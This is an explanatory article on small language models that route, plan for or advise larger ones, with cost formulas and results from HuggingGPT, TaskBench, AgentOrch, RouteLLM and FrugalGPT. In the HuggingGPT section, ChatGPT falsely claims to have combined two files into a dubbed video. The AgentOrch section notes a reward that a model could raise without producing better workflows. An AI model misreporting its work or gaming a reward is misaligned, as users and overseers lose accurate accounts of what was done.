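# Small Models Guiding Large Ones: Planning, Routing and Reasoning Across Model Sizes

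## What does it mean for a small model to guide a large one?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. Larger models are generally more capable and cost more to run. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several dozen systems that combine a large and a small model. Often the large model directs the small one, but in some systems the small model does the directing. It may pick which large model to call, divide up the work, write reasoning or advice for the large model to use, or draft text for it to check. The guide is the model whose output decides or shapes what another model does on the same task, and the worker is the model that carries the task out.

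### Parameters, tokens and black boxes

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. No fixed line separates small from large. *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) counts models of 3 to 14 billion parameters as small, *MentorCollab* (2026) sets the limit at 8 billion, and the guide trained in *ExecTune* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) has 1.7 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with up to 1.6 trillion. The companies behind the best-known commercial models do not publish their parameter counts, so in many experiments "large" means the stronger and more expensive of the two models.

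Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Providers bill by the token and usually charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). The input, or prompt, contains the user's question and any instructions or documents the developer adds. In a guided system, it may also contain text written by the guide. Running a trained model on a prompt is called inference.

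A rationale, also called a chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes on the way to its answer, like the working in a maths exam. Many current models produce long rationales that the user never sees.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of a narrower job, such as answering questions about one company's products. It changes the model's parameters, so it requires access to them. Anyone can download the parameters of an "open-weight" model, but customers of most leading commercial models can't access them. They send in a prompt and get text back, so the model is a black box to them, and they can change only what goes into it.

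### Five kinds of guidance

In the lightest form of guidance, a small model only chooses which model will answer. Suppose one customer asks an online shop when a parcel will arrive, and another disputes a clause in a credit agreement. A small model, called a router, reads both messages and sends the parcel question to a cheap model and the dispute to an expensive one. It writes nothing for the model it selects. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, defines the goal as selecting the most suitable model from a pool for each query. A cascade reaches a similar result by trying the cheap model first and passing the task to the expensive one if the answer looks unreliable, so a hard question incurs the cost of both attempts.

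A small model acts as an orchestrator when it breaks a task into parts, sends each part with instructions to a suitable model or tool, and combines the results. If a family asks for help with a week's holiday, for example, it might break the request into finding flights, comparing hotels within the budget, and drawing up a daily schedule. A simpler guide writes one short plan and hands it to a single worker.

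A guide can also supply reasoning or advice about one particular input. For example, if someone uploads their income records and asks how much tax they owe, a small model trained on the tax rules can add a note to the large model's prompt that part of the income is from self-employment and falls under a separate schedule. The large model still does the calculation. Among the systems Wang and colleagues list, LM-Guided CoT has a small model write a rationale that a larger one uses to answer, and SuperICL adds a small model's predicted answer and confidence score to the large model's prompt.

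Plans, rationales and advice are all text that passes from guide to worker, and Lingam and colleagues describe them with one formula. In plain notation it is:

P(answer | task) = Σ P_guide(text | task) × P_worker(answer | task, text)

The sum runs over every text the guide might write. Each term multiplies the chance that the guide writes that text by the chance that the worker gives the answer after reading the task and the text. A guided system can therefore fail because the guide rarely writes a useful plan, or because it writes a sound plan that this particular worker cannot follow.

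The two models work together more closely when they write one answer together. In speculative decoding, which is meant to save time, a small model proposes the next few words, such as "Thank you for your order, which" in a reply to a customer. A large model checks these words all at once and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Other systems divide the answer by content, with the small model writing the easy parts and the large model the difficult ones.

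The last kind of guidance changes the large model's word probabilities, and the small model need not write any text. In an invented example, a clinic wants its letters in plain English. For the next word in a letter, the large model gives "physician" a probability of 60% and "doctor" 40%, while a small model trained on patient leaflets gives them 10% and 90%. Multiplying each word's two probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives "physician" about 14% and "doctor" about 86%. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a rule of this form, with an exponent that sets how strongly the small model's probability counts. The technique needs the large model's probabilities for each token, which many black-box services do not fully reveal. According to *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026), early examples include Contrastive Decoding and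 Proxy Tuning.

### Distillation, and guidance from large to small

Guidance differs from distillation, in which a large model writes answers and rationales, developers train a small model on them, and the small model then works alone. Zhang and colleagues contrast distillation with collaboration during inference, in which both models are available while the system handles requests and neither needs retraining. Distillation costs money once, before the small model is used, while guidance during use adds to the cost of every request.

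A single system can combine distillation with guidance. Lingam and colleagues had a strong model write strategies for training problems, kept those that the intended worker model could follow to a correct result, and fine-tuned a small model on them. This training is close to distillation, but the small model then guides another model by writing strategies for it.

When models are in use, large ones often guide small ones. In HuggingGPT (2023), a well-known example, a large model schedules smaller specialist models. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a larger orchestrator delegating to smaller workers as a common pattern, and offers a variation in which a smaller model does the whole job and asks a larger one for a short plan or correction when it gets stuck. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Anthropic's small Haiku model scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with its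 larger Opus model as adviser.

How much a model gains from an adviser depends a good deal on what decides when to ask. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) paired Google's Gemini 3 Flash as worker with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as adviser on 50 software repair tasks. Flash alone solved 18.0% and Pro alone 62.0%. When the language model coordinating the work chose when to ask, it requested advice less than once every two tasks, and the pair solved 29.3%. A separately trained controller, a table stating whether to consult the adviser in each of 24 situations, raised this to 48.0% at about half the cost of using Pro throughout. Random timing with slightly fewer consultations gave 28.0%. These results come from one pair of models, but they suggest that judging when a model needs help is a separate skill, which a language model may lack even when it uses help well.

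### Why let the weaker model lead?

Price is the plainest reason to have a small model guide a large one. On the May 2026 price list in *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B had the lowest output price, at $0.10 per million tokens, and its input price was the same. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's flagship costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which is 80 and 400 times as much. At these prices, a small model can read every request and write a page about it for almost nothing.

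A small model can also run on a phone, a laptop or an office server, where a large one will not fit. Wang and colleagues describe systems that use local models to protect privacy. For example, a model on a hospital's own computer can remove the names from a letter before a large model elsewhere processes the rest.

Developers can also train a small model when they cannot train the large one. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a small open-weight model to write advice for a black-box large model. The developer scores the large model's final answers and uses the scores to train the small model, leaving the large model unchanged. This can also help when the large model's weights are open, because a team that can comfortably train a model of 7 billion parameters may be unable to train one of 70 billion.

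The obvious objection is that the guide knows less than the model it guides. Li's test of 93 open-weight models on more than 1,300 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and institutions, supports this. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, so a small model released this year knows roughly as few facts as one released two years ago.

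By contrast, Li cites an estimate that reasoning and instruction-following capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 2023 model ten times its size on a standard test. If both findings hold, a small guide should do best at mostly procedural work, such as sorting requests or setting out steps, and worst when the right direction depends on an obscure fact.

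Developers can give a small model some of what it lacks. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2025) gave small models instructions written by a stronger model. Only the background knowledge in those instructions fixed the questions a small model always got wrong, while the procedures helped where it was uncertain between options.

The objection is also incomplete because a model's strength varies by task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter guide used by Lingam and colleagues answered 73.4% correctly by itself before any fine-tuning, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model it was going to guide, answered 70.9%. Some reported successes of small guides need to be read with such advantages in mind. Poor guidance can also do harm. An untrained adviser in Asawa and colleagues' tax experiment lowered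 the large model's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%.

### What a guided request costs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, give the cost of a request to a single model as its input tokens times its input price, plus its output tokens times its output price. A guided request involves several models, each billed at its own rates, so the cost is a sum over all of them:

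cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

In this example with invented prices, the guide costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and the worker costs $5 and $25 for the same amounts. A user sends a 1,000-token request, which the worker alone would answer in 2,000 tokens. With guidance, the guide reads the request and writes a 500-token plan, which is added to the worker's prompt, so the worker reads 1,500 tokens.

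| Cost in US cents | Guide reads | Guide writes | Worker reads | Worker writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | – | – | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| Plan, answer still 2,000 tokens | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 5.00 | 5.78 |
| Plan, answer cut to 1,200 tokens | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 3.78 |

The plan adds 0.28 cents to the cost of the request, nine tenths of it for the large model to read the plan and the rest for the small model's work. Shortening the large model's answer by 112 tokens, about 6%, would offset that cost. The plan could save more if it is good enough for a cheaper model to write the answer. At hypothetical prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a mid-priced model given the same plan and writing a 2,000-token answer would bring the total to 1.18 cents.

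Real bills are harder to predict, mainly because of hidden reasoning. Providers charge for it at the output rate although the user does not receive it, as *Switchcraft* (2026) notes. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), it made up a median 94.7% of spending on generated text across runs with reasoning switched on. A low price per token therefore does not guarantee a cheap job. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs on nine sets of tasks, and the model with the lower listed price cost more in total in 21.8% of comparisons. A revised version with twelve sets of tasks puts the figure at 32%. A small guide that produces thousands of hidden tokens before a two-line plan could lose much of its cost advantage. Providers do charge less for input they have recently processed, which helps when a worker rereads the same long prompt at every step. In the prices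 Sowietzki and colleagues used, these "cached" tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate.

A cheaper system is also not worth the savings if it is wrong too often. Lingam and colleagues therefore score a system by its expected reward (its accuracy, for example) minus λ times its cost, where λ is how much accuracy the user would give up to save a given amount of money. A guided system beats a stronger, more expensive model when λ times the money saved exceeds the accuracy lost. Their own guided system came within 1.7 percentage points of Claude Sonnet 4 at 38% lower cost. A website offering free homework help would probably accept that trade, but a firm that pays someone to find and correct each wrong answer might not.

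## How did HuggingGPT schedule tools, and can a small model do its job?

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses a large language model, OpenAI's ChatGPT, to split a user's request into tasks and assign each one to a model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. At the time, ChatGPT could only read and write text, but models on Hugging Face could caption photographs, detect objects, transcribe recordings or read text aloud. Developers typically published a written description with each model, so ChatGPT could choose a model by reading the descriptions, without any change to its parameters.

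HuggingGPT works in four stages: task planning, model selection, execution and a final summary. In one published example, a user writes "read the image example.jpg for me", and the image shows an invoice number.

### One request, four stages

In the planning stage, ChatGPT receives the request inside a longer prompt. The prompt lists the 24 kinds of task that the system supports, describes the format of a plan, and gives sample requests with their correct plans. It also contains the earlier conversation, so a user can refer back to a previous picture. ChatGPT replies with a list in which each entry has four slots: the kind of task, an identifier, the identifiers of any tasks it depends on, and its arguments (the inputs it needs). For the invoice, the list has two entries:

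| Task | Identifier | Depends on | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| image-to-text | 0 | –1 (nothing) | image: example.jpg |
| text-to-speech | 1 | 0 | text: resource-0 |

The user never mentioned speech. ChatGPT interpreted "read" as "read aloud" and added the second task itself. That task needed text that did not exist yet, so ChatGPT used the placeholder resource-0, which stands for the output of task 0.

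Next, ChatGPT picks a model for each task. Hugging Face has too many models to describe in one prompt, so the program first keeps only those of the right kind, ranks them by downloads, and shows ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few. ChatGPT returns the name of one model and a reason for choosing it. For the invoice, it chose a Microsoft model that recognises printed text and a Facebook model that turns English text into speech.

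The program then runs the plan. Task 0 returns "INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305". The program puts this text in place of resource-0 and starts task 1, which produces an audio file. Tasks that do not depend on each other run at the same time.

In the last stage, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their results, and writes a reply. Here it gave the invoice number, named both models and supplied the audio. If choosing each model takes one call, this small request needs four calls to ChatGPT: one to plan, two to choose models and one to write the reply.

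The summary can go wrong even when the tools work. In another published example, a user asked for a video of an astronaut walking in space, with dubbing. The plan contained a text-to-video task and a text-to-speech task, which produced two separate files. ChatGPT replied that it had combined them into a dubbed video, although the plan contained no such step.

HuggingGPT uses a large model to guide workers that are mostly smaller, such as the 1.7-billion-parameter video model. Developers have since reversed this arrangement by training small orchestrators to call larger models, but whether a small model can plan at all was already an open question in 2023.

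### Small planners in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested two open models of 7 billion parameters, Alpaca and Vicuna, as planners against GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. They collected 3,497 requests of three types. A single request needs one task, a sequential request needs several in a row, and a graph request has branches, so one task may use the results of several others. GPT-4 wrote the reference plans, and expert annotators also wrote plans for 46 of the more complex requests. The scoring covered only the kinds of task in each plan, not the tasks' arguments.

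One of the measures, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of planned tasks that are correct and the share of correct tasks that appear in the plan. If a plan has three tasks, two of them correct, and the reference has four, the shares are 67% and 50%, and F1 is 57%. For graph requests, which can have more than one good plan, GPT-4 also judged whether each plan was correct.

| Requests and measure (%) | Alpaca-7B | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
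|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, accuracy | 6.5 | 23.9 | 52.6 | – |
| Sequential, F1 | 22.8 | 22.9 | 51.9 | – |
| Graph, judged correct by GPT-4 | 13.1 | 19.2 | 50.5 | – |
| Sequential, human plans, accuracy | 0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 41.4 |
| Graph, human plans, accuracy | 4.2 | 10.1 | 20.8 | 58.3 |

GPT-3.5 scored at least twice as high as the better small model in every row. The first three rows partly measure agreement with GPT-4, which may favour another OpenAI model, but the models ranked in the same order on the human plans.

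Three experts also rated the system on 130 requests, this time with 13-billion-parameter versions of the open models. With Vicuna as controller, 79% of the plans could run, but only 16% of requests ended with a result that satisfied the user. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 91% and 63%.

The HuggingGPT paper lists four limits of its design. The plan is only as good as the language model that writes it, and nothing guarantees that it is feasible or the best one. Repeated calls to the controller make the system slow. Descriptions of many models do not fit into a prompt, even one of 32,000 tokens. The controller sometimes ignores the required format or answers wrongly, which breaks the program that depends on it. A smaller controller would make the system faster, but the test results suggest that it would write worse plans and make more of these output errors.

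### Choosing tools and linking them

Later that year the same group published *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), a larger test of planning. They built a graph of tools, linking two tools when, for example, one produces the type of input the other needs. They then picked parts of the graph and, for each part, had GPT-4 write a request that required exactly those tools. The resulting 17,331 requests cover Hugging Face models, multimedia tools and everyday services such as shopping.

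The test scores each stage of planning separately. One set of scores compares the model's written steps with the reference steps. "Node F1" measures whether the model chose the right tools, and "edge F1" measures whether it linked them correctly. Two more scores check the names and values of the arguments. In the invoice example, choosing a translation tool instead of text-to-speech would be a node error. Choosing both tools correctly but not recording that the second depends on the first would be an edge error, and the speech model would receive no text.

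Linking tools was much harder than choosing them. On the Hugging Face tools, the open model Mistral 7B scored 66.0% at choosing, close to GPT-3.5's 69.5%, but only 21.9% at linking, compared with GPT-3.5's 33.4%. GPT-4 scored 81.5% at choosing and 54.7% at linking. Even GPT-4 struggled with long plans, getting the entire graph right for 96% of requests that needed one tool but only 39% of those that needed six.

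In one encouraging result for smaller models, the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, which was trained on a great deal of computer code, slightly outscored GPT-3.5 at both choosing and linking tools on the everyday services. The paper suggests that practice with structured text helps a model write structured plans.

Linking the chosen tools has stayed difficult. In *DiG-Plan*, Li and Zhang (2026) tested planners on 501 TaskBench requests. An ordinary language model chose tools with an F1 of 63% and recovered only 20% of the links between them. Li and Zhang argue that such a model writes its list from left to right, so an early wrong choice distorts the rest. They instead used a diffusion language model, which drafts the whole list and revises it over several passes, and then had an ordinary model add the links. This raised the two scores to 73% and 27%. They note that a request may have several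 valid plans while the test accepts only one, so some answers marked wrong may be workable.

Small planners can also improve if they have less to do. In *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, a separate team, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), divided the work among three copies of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. A planner decides what to do next, a caller writes the request to the tool, and a summariser writes the final answer. The team first trained one model on the whole job, then trained each copy further on its own part. Without the initial training on the whole job, the system was worse at calling tools than a single model of the same size.

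The trio beat a single 13-billion-parameter model on most measures. On tasks with familiar tools, it made the right decision about the next step 88.9% of the time, against 81.0% for the larger model, which was slightly better at choosing the exact tool and its arguments. In live tests on ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use real online services, the trio completed 70.9% of tasks, against 64.8% for ChatGPT and 71.1% for GPT-4. These results are from early 2024, and ChatGPT did the judging. The trio had also trained on ChatGPT's solutions to the same kind of task, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 had no special training, so the results don't show that a small model can match GPT-4 as a planner outside the kind of work it trained for.

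### Deciding what can run at once

A scheduler must also decide which tasks can run together. *TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 200 compound requests and 141 tools. A typical request is to check the dates of upcoming holidays, suggest a destination, write an itinerary and arrange a hotel.

Models differed widely in how they scheduled their tool calls. On the harder half of the test, GLM-4.5 called tools one after another, in 35 rounds on average, and completed 64.7% of the work in 218 seconds. GPT-4o made many calls at once and took 2.5 rounds and 77 seconds, but completed only 45.1%. QwQ-32B called nearly everything in a single round, including tools that needed other tools' results, and completed 29.4%.

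The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, completed 26.8% of tasks, less than half the 56.7% completed by the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, but each attempt was far cheaper. Xu and colleagues estimate the cost of a success by dividing the cost of an attempt by the completion rate, which gives about half a cent for the small model and about one cent for the larger one. This calculation assumes that a user can recognise a failed attempt and try again, which is reasonable for a weather report but less so for a hotel booking.

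They also trained the small model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. With only 100 training tasks, completion rose by 6% and running time fell by 14%.

### Writing the whole workflow in advance

HuggingGPT writes its complete task list before running any tools. Other early agents, such as AutoGPT, chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Shen and colleagues thought neither approach was clearly better. Choosing step by step requires many calls to the language model, and one mistake can lead to an endless loop. Planning in advance requires only one call, but the plan may contain undetected errors.

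Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOrch*, compared the two approaches on the same tasks. They started from 650 workflows created with Workato, a business automation product. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The workflows use 64 tools from services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. Each workflow has several variants with different inputs and conditions, for a total of 3,220 variants. A refund workflow, for example, might have one variant with a small refund, one that needs a manager's approval, and one in which the customer database returns an error.

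Under the first approach, the model reads the task description and writes an entire workflow, including its branches and loops, before it sees any actual input. The same workflow then runs on every variant with no further calls to the model. Under the second, the model sees the input, makes one tool call, reads the result and decides on the next call.

The main score, orchestration accuracy, is the average of two parts. The first part is the share of five yes-or-no checks that the run passes: whether the workflow called the right tools, called them in the right order, ran without unexpected failures, supplied the required arguments, and took the right branch. The second part gives full credit if the run made all the changes it should have made and no others, and zero otherwise. A workflow that does everything correctly except send the refund to the wrong account gets 80% on the first part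 and zero on the second, so it scores 40%. A workflow too faulty to run scores zero. A stricter measure, final accuracy, requires both the changes and the final output to be right.

Checking the order of steps can penalise a sensible alternative, an objection Li and Zhang raise about TaskBench. Liu and colleagues reply that a company's procedure is part of the task, because approving a payment after it is made breaches that procedure even if the accounts end up correct. Their task descriptions therefore state any required order.

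They tested 31 models, from half a billion parameters up to the large commercial models of 2026. This is a selection:

| Orchestration accuracy (%) | Workflow in advance | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.6 | 30.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 13.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 28.6 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning | 59.9 | 68.4 |

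Every model was more accurate when it decided step by step than when it wrote the workflow in advance. The gap was 40.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, the best model in the test. Across all the models, accuracy for workflows written in advance fell from 18.8% when the task needed one or two tool calls to 8.3% when it needed six or more, while step-by-step accuracy barely changed.

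Step-by-step accuracy is a less reliable measure of small models' ability than it seems. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored 36.5%, more than its 7-billion-parameter relative. Some variants probably require little action, such as when a condition is false or a list is empty, and a model that does almost nothing would pass the check on changes. Doing almost nothing would not work for a model that writes the workflow in advance, because it must first produce something that runs. Qwen 3 4B failed to do so for 62% of variants, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 93%.

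Planning in advance costs less. For the models whose usage Liu and colleagues report, the step-by-step approach made 15 to 35 times as many calls to the language model and generated 1.4 to 5.3 times as many tokens. These figures exclude input tokens, and each step-by-step call has to include the task description and tool list again. The difference in cost could therefore be larger, although discounts for repeated input would reduce it.

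### Repairing and training the planner

Most failed workflows never ran, so the obvious remedy is to show the model its mistakes. Liu and colleagues ran each model's workflow, returned the tool calls, results and errors, and asked the model for a complete revised workflow. After three rounds of this replanning, all eight models they tested had improved, by 6.2 points on average. The gain was almost the same, 6.1 points, on variants that had not been used for feedback, so the models had not just fixed the cases they saw.

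Most of the improvement came from making broken workflows valid, which accounted for 93% of the gain in the three models analysed closely. The usual faults were wrongly specified arguments and bad references to another step's output, the same kind of link as HuggingGPT's resource-0. A program can find these faults without running the workflow, and showing the models only its error messages recovered about three quarters of the gain.

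Accuracy also rose, by an average of 10 points across six models, when the models built a workflow one piece at a time with an automatic check after each addition. Qwen 2.5 3B went from 2.2% to 22.8%, but Qwen 3 4B fell from 13.8% to 6.9%, so the method needs testing on the particular model being used.

The largest average gain came from training. Liu and colleagues took 3,000 other Workato workflows, paired each with a task description, and fine-tuned five open models to write the complete workflow from the description. They then trained the models further with GRPO. Accuracy for workflows written in advance changed as follows:

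| Orchestration accuracy (%) | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 13.8 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.3 | 17.9 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.1 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 28.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 |

The average gain is 12.2 points if we take the better of the two trained versions of each model. This is slightly generous, because we choose the better version after seeing the test scores. Fine-tuning alone gives 10.3 points.

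Reinforcement learning added 1.7 to 4.0 points for three models and slightly lowered the scores of the other two. It improved final accuracy for only two of the five, and one of those gains was negligible. This may be partly because the reward measured how closely a workflow's tools, arguments and structure matched a reference, without running the workflow, so a model could increase its reward without producing a workflow that worked any better. This stage also used a smaller training set of 1,000 tasks, chosen because they were short enough to fit the length limits.

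The trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 still did well for a small model. It scored 27.2%, almost level with GPT-4o's 28.1% and well above the 10.1% of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the family that ran HuggingGPT. Its final accuracy was 10.7%, against 10.3% for GPT-4o. Both models therefore made a wrong change or gave a wrong output in roughly nine runs out of ten, far too often for a company to leave either unsupervised. The training and test workflows also came from the same automation product and shared many tools. The trained model might do as well on new workflows similar to those a company already has, but Liu and colleagues did not test it on unrelated kinds of automation.

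## How does a small router decide which model should answer?

Unlike the planners described above, a router only picks a model. To pick well, it needs to estimate how likely each model is to answer the request correctly and how much its answer will cost.

### The decision rule

For a request x, let q(x) be a model's predicted chance of success and c(x) the predicted cost of its answer. A common rule is to choose the model with the highest value of:

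q(x) − λ × c(x)

As before, λ is the weight the user gives to cost. If λ is zero, price doesn't matter and the router picks whichever model is most likely to be right. If λ is very large, the router sends nearly every query to the cheapest model. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) notes that this rule gives the best accuracy for a given average budget, provided the predictions are accurate.

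Many routers choose between only two models, a weak cheap one and a strong expensive one. The rule then becomes: call the strong model if

q_strong(x) − q_weak(x) > λ × (c_strong(x) − c_weak(x))

The left side is the accuracy gained by using the strong model. If the price difference is about the same for every request, the right side is a fixed number that the developer can set as a threshold.

The routing rule depends on the gain, which is the large model's expected improvement over the small one. Gain differs from difficulty, because a question that both models would get wrong is hard, but using the large model for it brings no improvement. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* describes RouteLMT, a translation router that predicts this gain directly.

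### An example with a threshold

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 customer messages a day and has a router whose predictions are accurate. Its cheap model costs 0.1 cents per message and its strong model costs 2 cents. These figures are invented.

| Type of message | Messages | Cheap model correct | Strong model correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, balances | 500 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
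| Explaining a fee | 300 | 85% | 95% | 10 points |
| Comparing loan contracts | 150 | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Old legal disputes | 50 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The bank can now move the threshold and see what happens:

| Call the strong model if the gain exceeds | Messages to strong model | Correct answers | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0 | 810 | $1.00 |
| 30 points | 150 | 870 | $3.85 |
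| 15 points | 200 | 880 | $4.80 |
| 5 points | 500 | 910 | $10.50 |
| 0 points | 1,000 | 915 | $20.00 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 points adds 60 correct answers for $2.85, or less than 5 cents each. Lowering it from 5 points to 0 adds only five more for $9.50, or $1.90 each. If a correct answer is worth 25 cents to the bank, spending an extra 1.9 cents on a message makes sense only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 7.6 percentage points. The bank should therefore use the strong model for fees, loans and disputes, and spend $10.50 a day.

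Three comparisons show how good such a router is. The simplest is with a random mix, which a router must beat at the same cost to have learned anything useful. If the bank sent 200 randomly chosen messages to the strong model, it would also spend $4.80 but get about 831 correct answers instead of the router's 880.

A router can also be compared with the best single model, which gets 915 answers right for $20 when called every time. The last comparison is with a perfect router, or oracle, which always picks the cheapest model that will answer correctly. If the strong model can answer everything the cheap one can, the oracle calls the strong model only for the 105 messages that it gets right and the cheap one gets wrong. The oracle also gets 915 right, for about $3. Real models fail on different questions, so an oracle usually beats the best single model on accuracy too. Researchers can calculate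 the oracle's score only after running every model on every question.

### Learning from votes and past requests

*Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) describes an early router that chooses between two models. It predicts how difficult a request is, and the operator can adjust the desired quality while the system is running. The router is a version of BERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it, and it learned from an automatic score of answer quality. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that sending 40% of requests to the smaller model caused no measured drop in quality with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and a 2.9% drop with Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-turbo.

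Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, used human preferences instead. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained routers on about 65,000 of these votes to predict the chance that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's. A router calls the strong model when this chance reaches a threshold, α.

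The votes covered 64 models, so very few compared any particular pair. Ong and colleagues therefore grouped the models into ten tiers by their ranking on the site. They counted the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak, and trained the router on votes that compared a strong model with a weak one.

They tried four designs:

- The simplest does no training in advance. It compares a new request with past ones and gives more weight to votes on similar requests.
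- Matrix factorisation, a technique from film recommendation, represents each model and each request as a list of numbers and combines them into a score.
- A BERT classifier predicts the winner from the text of the request.
- A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters does the same.

To compare them, Ong and colleagues measured how many requests had to go to GPT-4, the strong model, to close half the quality gap between it and the weaker Mixtral 8x7B. The table gives the best of the four designs in each case. Choosing the best design after seeing the test results makes the routers look slightly better than they are.

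| Share of requests sent to GPT-4 to close half the gap | Random mix | Router trained on votes | Router with extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended requests) | 49.0% | 25.3% | 13.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.1% | 45.0% | 35.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 50.0% | 53.6% | 33.6% |

Trained on votes alone, the routers worked well on open-ended requests, which resemble what people type into Chatbot Arena, but were close to random on exams and maths. The extra data for the exams was only about 1,500 questions with known answers. For the other two tests, it was about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700. The paper's largest saving, 3.66 times, is relative to a random mix of models (49.0% against the router's 13.4%), not to using GPT-4 throughout.

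A larger router was not always better. When trained only on the votes, the BERT classifier needed to send 78.1% of MT Bench requests to GPT-4, far more than the random mix. Matrix factorisation gave the best result on MT Bench and cost $3.32 per million requests to run. Even the most expensive router added no more than 0.4% to the cost of GPT-4's answers.

Avengers, a later router included in the benchmark described below, sorts past requests into 64 groups by similarity, records which model did best in each group, and sends each new request to the best model for its group. It doesn't require training a neural network of its own.

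Other systems use a language model to make or prepare the choice. In *VDAR-Router* (2026), a language model analyzes the skills a request needs, and the system then ranks the candidate models by how well they did on past requests with similar analyses. The router in *Router-R1* (2025) is itself a language model. It reasons about the request, calls a model, reads the reply and can then call another, which makes it close to an orchestrator. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that takes cost into account.

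### Cascades: answer first, then decide

*Doing More with Less* (2025), a survey, distinguishes routing before a model generates a response from routing afterwards. A router has to predict which model to use from the request alone, while a cascade can check the cheaper model's answer before deciding.

The best-known early example is *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which chooses from 12 commercial models. It learns which three to call, in what order, and what score an answer needs to be accepted. DistilBERT, a small model, reads the question and answer together and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct.

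One test used 10,000 financial news headlines. For each one, the models had to say whether it implied that the price of gold was going up, going down, staying the same, or none of these. With a budget of a fifth of GPT-4's cost, FrugalGPT learned this procedure:

1. Ask GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Accept its answer if the score is above 0.96.
2. Otherwise ask J1-Large, which has 7.5 billion. Accept its answer if the score is above 0.37.
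3. Otherwise ask GPT-4 and use its answer.

This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for every headline and was 1.5 percentage points more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because cheap models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong, which happened on up to 6% of headlines. Matching GPT-4's accuracy cost $0.60 instead of $33.10, a saving of 98.3%. Matching it saved 73.3% on legal sentences and 59.2% on reading comprehension.

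These tasks suited a cascade because the headline task has only four possible answers and the scorer was trained on examples of the same task it was later tested on. Chen and colleagues say that a cascade needs labelled examples similar to the requests it will handle. A cascade also wastes money when the scorer rejects good answers. In one of their examples, all three models gave the same answer, but the system paid for all three because the scorer rated the first two answers too low to accept.

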